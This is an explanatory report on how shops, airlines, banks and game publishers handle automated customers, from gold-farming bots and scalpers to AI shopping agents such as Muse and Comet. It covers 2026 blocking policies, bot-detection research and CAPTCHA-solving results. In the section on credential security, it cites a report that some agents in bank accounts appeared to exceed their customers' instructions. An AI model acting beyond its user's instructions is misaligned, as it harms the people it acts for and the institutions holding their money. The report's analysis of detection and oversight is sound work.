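# Governing AI agents that buy and trade online for people: lessons from game bots and ticket scalpers

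## From game bots and ticket scalpers to AI agents that shop

An AI agent is software that uses a general AI model to carry out a multi-step task, such as a purchase, on a person's instructions. Agents now search for products, fill shopping carts and pay on websites designed for people. The owners of these sites have to decide whether to admit agents, how much to sell them and whom to hold responsible when an order goes wrong. Game publishers, ticket sellers and retailers have faced versions of these decisions for more than twenty years because of bots, programs that use a site or a game automatically. AI agents are also bots, but the older kind follows a fixed script.

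Suppose a woman needs running shoes by Friday. She tells Muse, a personal agent from Meta, to find her usual model in her size for under $120. Muse opens a shoe shop's website in its own browser, searches, puts a pair in the cart, fills in her address and card number, and places the order. She is the user, the person the agent acts for. Meta is the operator, the company that runs the agent as a product. The shop is the site, which in other cases might be an airline, a bank or a ticket seller.

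When an AI agent buys something online, the shop receives a series of page requests from a browser, ending in a payment. A script that buys up concert tickets sends much the same series, and most of the difficulty in governing shopping agents starts with this similarity.

### Twenty years of bots

Bots first became a business in online games. In the big multiplayer games of the early 2000s, players earned a game's currency by killing monsters and gathering materials. Much of this was dull, so some players set a program to do it while they slept. Others noticed that players would pay real money for game gold, and ran bots in bulk to supply it, a trade called gold farming. The market was large, as World of Warcraft alone had more than 11.5 million subscribers by the end of 2008. The trade continues, and Annila, Saari and Rintala (2026), in *Botting industry in online multiplayer games*, describe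 bot farms on cloud servers and note that in some parts of the world a person can make a full-time living running them.

Ticket sellers faced the problem in the same years. Scalpers, who buy scarce goods to resell above the original price, could use programs to request seats the moment a sale opened and complete the order before a fan had typed a name. In 2016 the US Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, which bans bypassing ticket sellers' security measures and purchase limits. By then scalpers were using similar programs to buy limited-edition sneakers, and in late 2020 they used them to buy new game consoles and graphics cards, which were scarce worldwide.

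OpenAI and Perplexity released the agents that arrived in 2025 as consumer products that could operate a web browser for almost any errand, not as tools for beating other shoppers to a sale. When ChatGPT gained Instant Checkout that autumn, Edwards (2025) wrote in *Examining AI Agent Traffic* that agent shopping might be the largest change in buying habits since people began to shop on their phones. The leading products have changed so quickly that a site that wrote its rules around Perplexity's Comet in spring 2026 would have had to rewrite them by the end of October. In April 2026, HUMAN Security (2026), a company that sells protection against bots, found that browser-based agents, led by Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, made up about 71% of activity among the ten busiest agents. Meta launched Muse on September 8. By October, Muse was sending 59% of all agent requests and Comet 3.6%, according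 to later HUMAN figures that Rijo (2026) reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set Muse up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

Throughout this history, sites and bot makers have repeatedly adapted to each other. In a game, the publisher typically starts by adding a program that scans each player's computer for known bots. This works until bot makers release versions that the scan does not match. The publisher then moves the check to its own servers, where it can study how characters behave over hours of play, and closes a large batch of suspect accounts at once. Bot makers rebuild, and the publisher starts looking for the next signal. Annila and colleagues call this an endless game of cat and mouse. It continues because a gold farmer can still profit from an account that gets banned, as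 long as it earns more than it cost before the ban. Stricter checks also harm honest users by producing more false positives, which are legitimate customers or players whom the site wrongly flags as abusive.

### What sites complain of

The most familiar complaint about bots is that they capture scarce goods. Suppose a shop has 1,000 consoles to sell at $500 each, while the same console sells for $800 on resale sites. A scalper whose bots buy 400 of them could make $300 on each, or $120,000 in total, and can afford to spend a fair part of that on better software. The 400 people who would otherwise have bought those consoles must pay $300 more or go without. The shop takes in $500,000 whether fans or scalpers buy, so it is harmed only later, when its customers are angry and trust it less.

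In games, bots do slower damage to an economy that all the players share. Bots that kill monsters around the clock bring new gold into circulation, so prices rise until people who play a few hours a week cannot afford what they need. Other bots gather materials and flood the market with them. Annila and colleagues describe how this drives the price of those materials down to almost nothing, which ruins ordinary players who made a living in the game by collecting them. Shops have a milder version of the problem. A bot that keeps checking a price or the number of seats left can look like a crowd of interested buyers, and Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) warns that such artificial demand signals make a company's own sales data hard to interpret.

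The remaining complaint is that automation costs the site money. Imperva, another seller of bot protection, notes that even harmless automation puts a sustained load on systems that companies built for human visitors. Sites may lose more in missed advertising and add-on sales than they spend handling this load. A person who shops for a laptop bag also looks at sponsored listings and offers of an extended warranty, but agents are "less susceptible to online ads geared to humans", according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

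The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, estimated the revenue at risk for two companies that refuse outside shopping agents. Amazon sold $68.6 billion of advertising in 2025. At a profit margin of about 50%, that yields $34.3 billion, nearly all of the $34.4 billion that Amazon earned outside its cloud business. United Airlines took in $4.8 billion in seat and baggage fees, against a total operating income of $4.7 billion. Both comparisons overstate the danger somewhat. The 50% margin is an estimate, and the United comparison sets fees before costs against profit after costs. Some of this revenue would also remain, since most people still shop for themselves and an agent will pay for a checked bag if its user has one. But the sums are large enough to give a site a motive for refusing agents that is unrelated to protecting its customers. A site that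 earns its money differently doesn't have this motive. Shopify, which runs the checkout for independent shops, collects the same cut whether a person or an agent places the order, and in September it opened that checkout to browser agents.

### Automated and abusive come apart

A scalper's bot works against the site's other customers, while an AI agent usually works for one of them. The woman with the running shoes buys one pair to wear, at the listed price, and deprives nobody of anything. Of the three complaints, only the last could apply to her, because she saw no advertisements.

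For two decades, sites could block all automated traffic as abusive and lose almost no honest sales, because hardly any ordinary shoppers used a program to shop. The same rule now turns away paying customers, and possibly valuable ones. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count of the orders that agents placed with merchants on its network over the Black Friday weekend, gives an average of $218 for an agent's order and $98 for a direct purchase. Forter advises shops to judge the identity and intent behind an order instead of challenging every automated browser. It sells fraud screening and so stands to gain from that advice, though the order averages do not depend on it. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that security firms used to divide automated traffic into good bots, such as search engines' crawlers, and bad ones, and that agents have become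 a third category.

Shops could more easily tell shopping agents from unwanted bots if the agents used a separate checkout channel. ChatGPT and Google do this through commerce protocols, which are agreed formats that let a shop hand its checkout directly to the agent. Muse and xAI's Grok instead use the shop's ordinary pages, clicking and typing as a person would. The share of agents' orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23. The agents that grew fastest are therefore the ones that most resemble the bots shops spent years learning to block.

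The new rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. Nothing in an agent's design stops a user from asking it for ten consoles to resell, and Forter expects fraud rings to use the same tools as everyone else. Ten thousand agents, each acting honestly for one fan, could also enter a ticket sale in the same second and leave nothing for fans without agents. In games, the player who let a bot gather gold overnight was a paying customer whose software acted for him. Publishers banned him because everyone else had earned their gold by playing, and automation broke the terms on which they competed. Buyers compete in a similar way for front-row seats but not for shoes, which suggests that what is on sale matters at least as much as what kind of program is buying.

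### How much traffic is automated, and how much of it shops

Bots of all kinds now generate more web traffic than people do, according to figures from Cloudflare and Imperva. Cloudflare's network stands in front of more than 20% of the web. *The Internet has a second audience*, which Cloudflare published on September 30, 2026, reports that over half the traffic reaching those sites is automated. Cloudflare's public tracker put bots at 57.6% of HTTP requests in June, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, and Tunguz cites 60.6% for August, counting only requests for web pages themselves. Imperva's own data put the share at a little over 53% for 2025, up from 51% in 2024.

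These are shares of requests, which are individual calls for a page or file, so a crawler that copies a thousand pages counts far more than a person who reads one article. The totals also include search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect text to train AI models. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, writing for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, say that "agent traffic" has passed the halfway mark, but their figure covers all non-human traffic. Agents like Muse and Comet are a very small part of it. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarizes HUMAN's analysis of more than a quadrillion interactions in 2025, in which agents made up 1.7% of the traffic generated by AI companies' software. Akamai, which also carries and protects web traffic, found that AI bots of every type made up only 1% to 1.5% of all bot traffic at US commerce sites, before the agents of autumn 2026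 appeared. Multiplying the two companies' figures puts agents at around 0.02% of bot traffic, though this is only a rough estimate because the companies watch different sites. Even after the sixteenfold growth in agent requests that HUMAN measured between February and October 2026, agents would still be well under 1% of bot traffic.

The traffic is clearly growing, but the firms that measure it disagree about how much. Rijo reported that HUMAN's count for October was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's. DataDome, a competitor, recorded a rise of 41.5% over the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Cheq, which verifies shopping agents for brands, reported a hundredfold rise in 45 days (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). Each firm sees only its own clients' sites and defines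 the category differently. For example, 8.8% of the requests in HUMAN's October total came from a browser that OpenAI makes mainly for software developers. All three firms also sell to sites that worry about agents.

Purchases are a narrower measure of agent activity, and a more useful one for a shop. Holiday reports often quote AI referrals, which count people who click through to a shop from a chatbot and then buy for themselves. Marketplace reports Adobe's early figure for these, a rise of more than 150% in a year. Forter counts only orders placed by an agent, and found 197 times as many between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season. The base must have been tiny, because agents still accounted for less than 1% of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Agents mostly browse.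 In October, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, though the number of checkout requests had roughly doubled in a month. The 1.9% figure makes buying look rarer than it is, because both people and agents open many product pages for each purchase.

### Three questions for a site

Sites therefore have some time to settle their rules before agents become a large share of their customers, though perhaps not much if growth continues at its present rate. If a site can no longer separate welcome visitors from unwelcome ones by checking whether they are automated, it needs to ask other questions.

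A site may want to know which operator runs an agent and which person sent it, but it currently has no proof of either in most cases. Arkose Labs, which guards logins and checkouts for banks, retailers and game companies, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*).

A limit of four tickets per customer works only if the site can detect when a scalper is using many accounts to pose as different customers.

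If Muse orders the wrong shoes, or breaks a rule in the shop's terms that its user never read, the cost could fall on the woman who gave the instruction, on Meta, or on the shop that took the order.

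## Deciding which automated customers to admit

A site can block all AI agents, admit only those it has approved, charge agents for access, or admit them all and limit what they may do.

Blocking takes the least work, because the site needs no agreement with anyone and does not have to judge one operator against another. The adviser Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, adds that blocking gives sites time, which is useful when the leading agents change every few months. But the site loses a sale whenever a blocked agent would have bought something and its user does not return to buy it.

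Approving agents one at a time lets the site negotiate terms with each operator. It can ask the operator to cover the cost of mistaken orders or to show users the shop's own offers, and it can cut off an operator that breaks the deal. But the site has to recognize an approved agent when it arrives, which is only starting to become possible. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began cryptographically signing some of Muse's requests around October 12. Large sites also may not bother to negotiate with small operators.

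Charging agents for access suits a site whose product is information. A person who reads restaurant reviews on Yelp also sees advertisements. An agent collects the reviews without viewing the advertisements, and Yelp earns nothing from the restaurant meal that follows. A shop has less need to charge for access because it already makes a margin on whatever the agent buys.

A site that admits every agent under set limits judges visitors by what they do rather than by the software they use. It keeps all its honest buyers and treats an agent that buys one pair of shoes the same as a person who does. This policy also takes the most work, because the site must be able to tell one customer from another.

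In practice these choices overlap. Companies that announced bans in autumn 2026 often banned only agents that lacked their permission, so a ban would become an approval scheme once the company approved its first agent. Neely interprets Yelp's position as setting a price for access, and suspects that some of the other refusals are also first steps in negotiating one.

### What companies did in autumn 2026

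In September, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after first asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether. It cited security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Sites usually tell bots to stay away through robots.txt, a public file that lists programs by name. Muse had no name that Amazon could list, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead, according to Manic (2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). By mid-October, users of xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct reported that the agents could not use Amazon either. The Verge collected these reports in an article that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length.

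Shopify's decision to admit agents in September was a reversal. MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents* had earlier described both Shopify and Amazon adding code to keep agents out. Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers that let Muse shop on their sites, rather than fight Amazon over the block.

Refusals spread beyond shops in October. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts, and Delta Air Lines stopped agents from booking tickets. Yelp said it would admit only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Among the large travel sites, Booking refused agents while Expedia chose to work with them, according to *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on the Financial Times.

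Williams-Sonoma, which also owns Pottery Barn, wrote the most detailed rules. Customers may not let any agent, assistant or bot use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission, and any automated tool on its sites must identify itself as automated. The company also reserves the right to block an agent even if the customer has authorized it. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) connects the timing of the new terms to an August court ruling. In Amazon's suit over Perplexity's Comet, a federal appeals court held that the user, not the operator, visits a site through an agent, but it left sites free to set rules in their terms of service.

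The largest change since October came on November 11, when United Airlines amended its contract of carriage with passengers to bar unauthorized agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets.

Most sites have not decided which automated customers to admit. Encore AI, a company that builds agents, sent simulated personal assistants to more than 1,500 organizations in 25 industries. In the Fortune article *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026), the company's founder reports that 94% of the organizations had no way to accept a direct connection from an agent, and 26% blocked agents that identified themselves as agents. The assistants read only public pages and never signed in, so the scan cannot show how many sites would have stopped them at checkout.

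### Would a purchase by hand do the same harm?

Companies and critics have given several reasons for refusing agents. One way to test each reason is to ask whether the harm would remain if the customer had done the same thing by hand. If it would, the agent is not the cause, and banning agents is a poor remedy.

Credential security passes this test best. If a customer gives an agent her bank password, the agent's operator may hold it too, along with the passwords of its other users. One break-in could then expose the customers of many banks and shops, none of which chose the operator or can inspect its defenses. The password also gives the agent far more access than it needs. She may want it only to pay the electricity bill, but the same login would let it move her savings. A bank could fix this by letting her approve an agent for one kind of task and withdraw the approval later, but Ginzburg's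 scan found that only 1% of organizations offer anything like this. Banks therefore have a good reason to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, but a weaker one to refuse agents that would use narrower access if the banks offered it.

A thief with a stolen card does the same damage whether he or an agent types the number, but agents do change disputes over mistaken orders. People who order the wrong size by hand can hardly deny having placed the order, while an agent's user may honestly say that she never asked for what arrived. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported in October that some agents inside bank accounts appeared to have exceeded their customers' instructions, although Reuters could not immediately confirm this. Williams-Sonoma has tried to settle such disputes in advance with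 terms that make customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, authorized or not. If that clause is enforceable, the company has less need of the ban that accompanies it.

In the reasons they gave in autumn 2026, companies hardly mentioned scarce stock, the classic complaint about bots. Ten people who each buy one console through an agent use up no more stock than if they had bought by hand. If one reseller buys all ten, other customers lose just as much whether he uses an agent or not. The agent saves him effort, but a purchase limit would stop him more directly than a ban on agents. In a sale that is over in seconds, however, the agent's speed itself puts people who shop by hand at a disadvantage.

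Lost advertising and add-on sales fail the test. A shopper who ignores the sponsored listings and declines the warranty costs Amazon as much as an agent that does the same, and shops don't ban people for that. Banks have a similar worry, that agents will move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay interest. Huxiu puts the deposits that earn no interest at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo at $1.6 trillion, and calculates that paying 1.5% on all of it would cost the three banks about $24 billion a year. The true cost would be lower, since many customers keep that money at hand to pay bills. A customer who moves $10,000 into an account paying 1.5% gains $150 a year, and her old bank has no more claim to that money when her agent makes the transfer than when she makes it herself.

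However, the test misses cumulative effects because it applies to one purchase at a time. Ten million shoppers skipping the advertisements could change what Amazon has to charge, even though a single shopper doing so makes no difference to the company.

### The sites' case and the operators' reply

The best argument for the sites starts from that last point. Advertising and optional extras pay for part of what every customer gets. An airline can sell a cheap basic fare partly because other passengers pay to choose their seats, and a retailer that earns billions from sponsored listings can accept a thinner margin on the goods. If agents remove this income, the site will have to raise its prices, including for people who shop for themselves. The site also has to deal with customers' complaints when an agent gets something wrong. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in late 2025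 that agents often showed incorrect prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). A company in this position can reasonably want a say in which agents shop there on its customers' behalf.

Amazon made part of this argument when it sought a court order against Perplexity, citing harm to its advertising business as well as its users' privacy, according to Parisi (2026). But the argument is a better reason to charge agents a fee than to ban them. If an agent's order brings in $3 less than an ordinary one because nobody saw the advertisements, the shop could charge the operator $3, or give its discounts only to people who browse. Either would protect other customers' prices and let the user keep her agent.

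Operators reply that a site cannot turn away an agent without turning away the person who sent it. Meta made this point about Muse, and Ginzburg describes how the site's losses might build up. An agent that fails to book on one site books on another, and the user never learns what she missed. The agent may then remember which site worked and go there first next time. AI companies also train and test agents on sites where tasks can succeed, so future models may learn to skip sites that block them. Ginzburg sells agents and offers no figures for any of these effects. The first seems almost certain where the goods are interchangeable, as running shoes are. It seems much less likely for a bank, because a customer is unlikely to move her mortgage when her agent cannot log in. The training effect is the most speculative of the three.

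He also observes, more troublingly for the sites, that their blocks stop agents that identify themselves but often miss agents that use an ordinary browser and the customer's password. Sites that rely on this identification to reject agents therefore give operators an incentive to leave it out.

### Sites that ban outside agents and run their own

Some companies that refuse other people's agents have built their own. Williams-Sonoma has Olive, its "AI Sous Chef", which KQED expects to be the only agent on its site. Amazon has a feature called Buy for Me, in which its agent buys products from other retailers' sites for Amazon customers. Some retailers told The Information that they believed Amazon was using bots to collect their listings, and complained that shoppers sometimes saw outdated product information. Amazon says that any retailer can opt out and that the feature is an experiment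 meant to help sellers find new customers.

Both of Amazon's positions allow the receiving site to refuse the agent, so they are consistent in that respect. They are harder to reconcile on security. Buy for Me visits other shops as an outsider with a customer's order, much as Muse visited Amazon. If such visits are dangerous in themselves, Amazon is exposing other shops to that danger.

A company's own assistant has a security advantage on the company's site, because the customer doesn't have to give her password to anyone else. But the assistant works for the seller, and Williams-Sonoma has little reason to build one that recommends a cheaper pan from another shop. An outside agent can recommend that pan. The competition worry is that a site could cite security to block the only assistants that compare its prices with other sellers' prices.

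Blocking agents does more harm when the site is large. If Williams-Sonoma turns away a cook's agent, she can send it to another cookware shop. But an agent that cannot see Amazon misses so much of the market that it is little use for comparing prices, and its user may return to Amazon's own assistant. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, which would shut out the largest operators. US law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, so an operator that challenged these blocks on competition grounds would probably have to show that Amazon dominates its market and is using them to stay dominant.

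### Blocks that nobody intended

Security checks sometimes block agents on sites whose owners want to admit them. Walmart is one of Meta's partners, yet prompts that ask visitors to prove they are human have stopped agents there, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. Companies installed these checks to stop scrapers and fraud, long before they had agreements with any agent operator, and the checks still block automated visitors.

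Users cannot easily tell whether a site has blocked their agent by accident or on purpose. The Verge reported complaints that agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, and suggested that more companies might be quietly blocking them. A recently tightened security filter would produce the same complaints. Counts of sites that "block agents" therefore probably overstate how many have decided to. A shop that has decided to admit agents also needs to test its checkout with a few of them to make sure they can use it. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for how agents and businesses communicate, which could make these failures rarer. In the meantime, Neely warns that sites may show more of these prompts to everyone, including people who shop by hand.

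### An airline chooses its policy

An airline that sells tickets on its own website has to decide whether to admit automated customers to fare search, booking and refunds, and a single rule for the whole site is a poor fit.

Fare search needs no password and commits nobody to anything, so the security reasons do not apply, but each search uses the airline's computing power. If a traveler's agent checks a fare from Chicago to Denver every ten minutes for thirty days, it makes 4,320 searches for one ticket. Searching by hand twice a day, she might have made 60. A cap of one search an hour would reduce the agent's total to 720, and she would still hear of a price cut within an hour. The airline can reasonably admit every agent under such a cap and charge companies that want to search more often.

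Booking is riskier. The agent needs the traveler's name, date of birth and means of payment, and a wrong date could cost her the whole fare. The airline's commercial worries are also greatest at this step. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the company wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Approval suits this step, and the airline could grant it to operators that agree to pay for their agents' mistakes and to show each traveler the seat and baggage options. The agent would fill in the form, and the traveler would check the date and pay on the airline's own page, so her card number would never reach the operator. If an operator accepted all these terms and the airline still refused, its remaining reasons would be mostly commercial.

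An agent handling refunds might cancel a trip its user still wants, and the airline may be unable to give the seat back once it has resold it. A thief who controls the agent might also ask for the money on a different card. The airline could let any agent check whether a refund is due and prepare the claim, then ask the traveler to confirm with a code sent to her phone, and pay only to the card she used for the ticket. These checks would protect her just as well from a thief who used no agent. The airline may pay more refunds because agents spare people the trouble of filling in the form, but it already owed that money.

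United applies one rule, a ban on AI agents, to nearly all of this. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) gives the airline's reasons as security and a possible breach of federal rules. Cross is more specific about the rules: passengers have to affirm certain things at check-in, and United maintains that they cannot legally delegate this to an automated system. If United is right, an agent should hand over to its user at that screen, but the requirement does not explain why an agent may not book the flight. United also reserves the right to cancel any reservation made in breach of the ban, so a traveler who never read the contract could lose her seat even though her agent booked the right flight and she paid in full.

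## Detecting bots by their behavior

A ban on agents, or a cap on their searches, works only if the site can recognize them. Few bots identify themselves, so sites look for signs of automation, which game publishers have been doing the longest.

### Scanning the player's computer

Blizzard, which publishes World of Warcraft, built a scanner called the Warden that runs alongside the game. It checks the programs open on the player's computer against a list of known bots and reports matches to Blizzard, which can suspend or close the account. Like antivirus software, the Warden misses a new or altered bot until someone adds it to the list.

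The scanner also runs on a machine that the player controls. *Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009) describes a popular bot called Glider that ran with administrator rights, which helped it evade the Warden. Other bots connect directly to the publisher's servers without the game program, so their owners don't have to install the scanner.

The scanner looks for bots by inspecting the other programs running on a player's computer, and most of the computers it inspects belong to honest players. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, regarded the Warden as spyware. Gianvecchio and colleagues concluded that scanning was ineffective as well as intrusive, and by then Blizzard was also suing bot makers. Most publishers came to prefer analyzing records on their own servers, which players cannot alter, according to Kang, Jeong and colleagues in *Multimodal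 Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (2016).

An online shop could not copy the Warden, because browsers do not let a website list the other programs on a visitor's computer. It can only watch what the visitor does on its pages and read the information the browser provides.

### What bots give away while they play

Each time a player gives a command, an online game sends a small packet of data to the server, and the timing of these packets can expose a bot. For *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues recorded 206 hours of Ragnarok Online played by four people and two bot programs. One bot sent most of its packets at multiples of a sixteenth of a second, because an internal timer set its pace. People's commands had no such rhythm, and people slowed down when the connection lagged.

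The researchers then combined two timing tests in two ways. A cautious scheme flagged a player as a bot only if both tests did. It was right 90% of the time and never flagged a person. An aggressive scheme flagged a player if either test did. It was right 95% of the time and missed fewer than 1% of the bots, but it also flagged some people. The sample included only four people, so the cautious scheme's lack of false positives is weak evidence of how it would perform in a game with millions of players.

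Bot makers could defeat the timing tests by adding long, irregular pauses like a person's. Chen and colleagues simulated this and found that the bot would take about four times as long to do the same work, so even a detector that bots can evade may reduce the damage they do. The timing tests did not stay useful, however. Platzer reports in *Sequence-Based Bot Detection in Massive Multiplayer Online Games* that newer games queue commands on the player's own computer, which blurs the timing.

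Movement paths do not depend on the network. In the shooting game Quake 2, people kept to the corridors, where they were harder to hit, and made frequent small changes of direction. Bots often stayed in the open plaza at the center of the map. A classifier that used only such differences in movement reached 95% accuracy given 200 seconds of play. World of Warcraft bots repeatedly follow a recorded route, since a bot that wandered at random could spend hours running into a wall. But the repetition takes time to appear, so Platzer considers looking for repeated routes unworkable in short battles.

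Mouse and keyboard input can reveal a bot faster. Gianvecchio and colleagues recorded 55 hours of World of Warcraft played by 30 people and 40 hours played by a bot called Glider. Glider finished every mouse drag within 0.3 seconds, while people did so 57% of the time. About 16% of Glider's keystrokes came less than a tenth of a second after the previous one, compared with 3% of people's. A neural network trained on such measurements identified the bot 99.8% of the time, after 39.6 seconds on average, and misclassified none of the 30 people as bots.

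These figures come from a narrow test. The 99.8% is based on many separate decisions about a single bot program in ten configurations. The researchers also chose the settings that produced no false positives on these same recordings, and nearly all the players were in a university lab. Without retraining, the network had a detection rate of 86.4% on a different bot in another game, Diablo 2, and flagged none of five people. This suggests that the network had learned something about bots in general, though less than one might infer from the 99.8%.

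Platzer compared the order of a character's actions in different fights by counting how many actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one fight's list into another's. If a mage casts fire, fire, frost in one fight and fire, frost, frost in the next, the fights differ by one action. In one comparison, a person's successive fights differed by about eight actions on average and a bot's by about three. Across 485,761 actions from 41 people and four bot programs, the method flagged every bot and no people. The honest players most at risk of being mistaken for bots were beginners, who know few spells and so repeat them.

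Bots can vary their routes and attacks, but gold farmers must accumulate gold somewhere before they can sell it. Park, Lee and Kim (2019), in *Show Me Your Account*, therefore ignored how characters behaved and tracked only their cash and items, using records from Aion, an online game from the Korean publisher NCSOFT. Their model found 98% of the bots, and 92% of the characters it flagged were bots. Park and colleagues still recommend using it to list suspects, because banning an honest player does more harm than leaving a bot in the game until a second check.

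### Grading a detector with the publisher's own bans

Kang and colleagues combined many of these signals in a study of 49,739 Aion characters over 88 days in 2010. NCSOFT had banned 7,702 of the characters as bots. A person can hardly harvest more than 1,000 items in a day, but 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000. Bots also stayed in the same group for hours and dealt with few other players.

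The best detector had an accuracy of 96.06%, meaning that it classified that share of all characters, human and bot, the same way NCSOFT did. A program that called every character human would have scored 84.5%, since that share of characters was not on the ban list. The detector caught 74.2% of the listed bots.

The test is also partly circular. NCSOFT's staff checked each ban by hand, but the list can include only bots that NCSOFT caught. The test treats any bot that NCSOFT missed as human, so a detector that correctly flags one is counted as making a false positive. The detector also learned from this list, so it would tend to repeat any mistakes NCSOFT makes consistently. The study by Park and colleagues has the same problem because it relied on judgments by NCSOFT's inspectors.

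Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. They examined their false positives week by week and concluded that these were people who had used a bot for a while, or bots not yet banned. This is plausible, since the flagged characters behaved much like known bots, but it is also the explanation that makes the detector look most accurate. A better test would have inspectors investigate a random sample of characters, including ones nobody suspects.

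### Why publishers ban in waves

A publisher that has identified a bot often leaves it running for weeks and then closes thousands of accounts on one day, in what players call a ban wave. The main reason is to hide how it detected the bot. If a bot maker releases a new version on Monday and its users lose their accounts on Tuesday, he knows that the new version failed and can try something else by Wednesday. If the bans come six weeks and five versions later, he has much more trouble working out what gave the bot away.

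Waiting also lets the publisher gather evidence. NCSOFT gave accounts penalty points for abnormal activity and blocked them only when the total was high, which protects players from being blocked over one evening of unusual play. A publisher can also use the time to trace where the gold goes. Kang and colleagues found five characters that received items by in-game mail from many other bots, more than 6,000 times in all. If NCSOFT had banned the senders at once, it would have warned whoever ran the five recipients.

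Delaying bans lets the bots keep earning. If a bot account costs $20 to set up and brings in $5 a day, the farmer loses $5 if the ban comes on the third day but makes $190 if it comes on the forty-second. Banning in waves therefore makes sense only if quick bans would soon teach bot makers to avoid detection altogether.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of whether bot detection works. Blizzard had banned thousands of accounts by 2009, but Gianvecchio and colleagues report that many players kept using bots. Closing 5,000 bot accounts removes most of the bots if there were 6,000, but only 5% if there were 100,000. The count also rises when bots multiply, and it includes farmers who return the next day with new accounts and honest players banned by mistake. A publisher could learn more from how long a new bot account survives, or from how much of the game's gold comes from bots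 before and after a wave of bans. Shops should be equally wary of a security firm's count of blocked requests.

### How rare bots make good detectors unreliable

Even an accurate detector flags many innocent people when bots are rare. Suppose a game has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2% are bots, and a detector catches 96% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 19,200 of the 20,000 bots and 9,800 of the 980,000 people, so about one in three of the 29,000 flagged accounts would belong to a person.

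Some real detectors are worse than this one. The scores published by Park and colleagues imply that about half their sample were bots and that their model flagged roughly 9% of the honest records. With the same error rates in a game where only 2% of accounts were bots, more than four in five accusations would be false. The 92% success rate depended on the unusually large share of bots in the sample.

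A publisher can lower the false positive rate, which is worthwhile even if more bots escape. If the detector in the first example wrongly flagged 0.1% of people instead of 1%, it would flag 980 of them, and 95% of all the players it flagged would be bots. The publisher can also check again before banning anyone. Chen and colleagues suggested watching everyone passively and giving a puzzle only to the suspects, which would interrupt 29,000 players instead of a million.

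Neither remedy helps a shop whose honest customers use agents. Suppose that 30% of a shop's 1,000,000 customers send an honest agent, 2% are abusive bots, and the rest shop by hand. A perfect detector of automation, which never misses a program and never flags a person shopping by hand, would flag 320,000 customers, of whom 20,000 are abusive. If the shop blocked everyone flagged, it would turn away 15 honest customers for each abusive one.

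Far fewer than 30% of customers use agents today. If 1% sent honest agents and 2% were abusive bots, two-thirds of the detector's flags would be correct, which some shops might accept. But as more people used agents, a larger share of its flags would be wrong, even if the number of abusive bots never changed.

Shops can learn most from the game methods that detect harm. Park and colleagues searched for the accumulation of wealth, which is what gold farmers are after, so their method would not flag a player who used a program only to walk across the map. A shop could likewise look for cases such as forty accounts sending consoles to one address, which would give it a reason to act whether a person or an agent had placed the orders.

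### Puzzles that AI models can solve

The usual second check on the web is a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle that a site sets to find out whether a visitor is a person. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic. The task should cost a person almost nothing but cost someone running a program a great deal, so that nobody can afford to open accounts or copy pages by the thousand.

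AI models have probably closed most of the gap with people at solving CAPTCHAs. On *Open CaptchaWorld* (spring 2025), a benchmark with 20 types of CAPTCHA, people solved 93.3% and every AI model scored far lower. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%. The two tests used different puzzles, so the 90% and the 93.3% are not directly comparable. AI companies have released stronger models since the second test.

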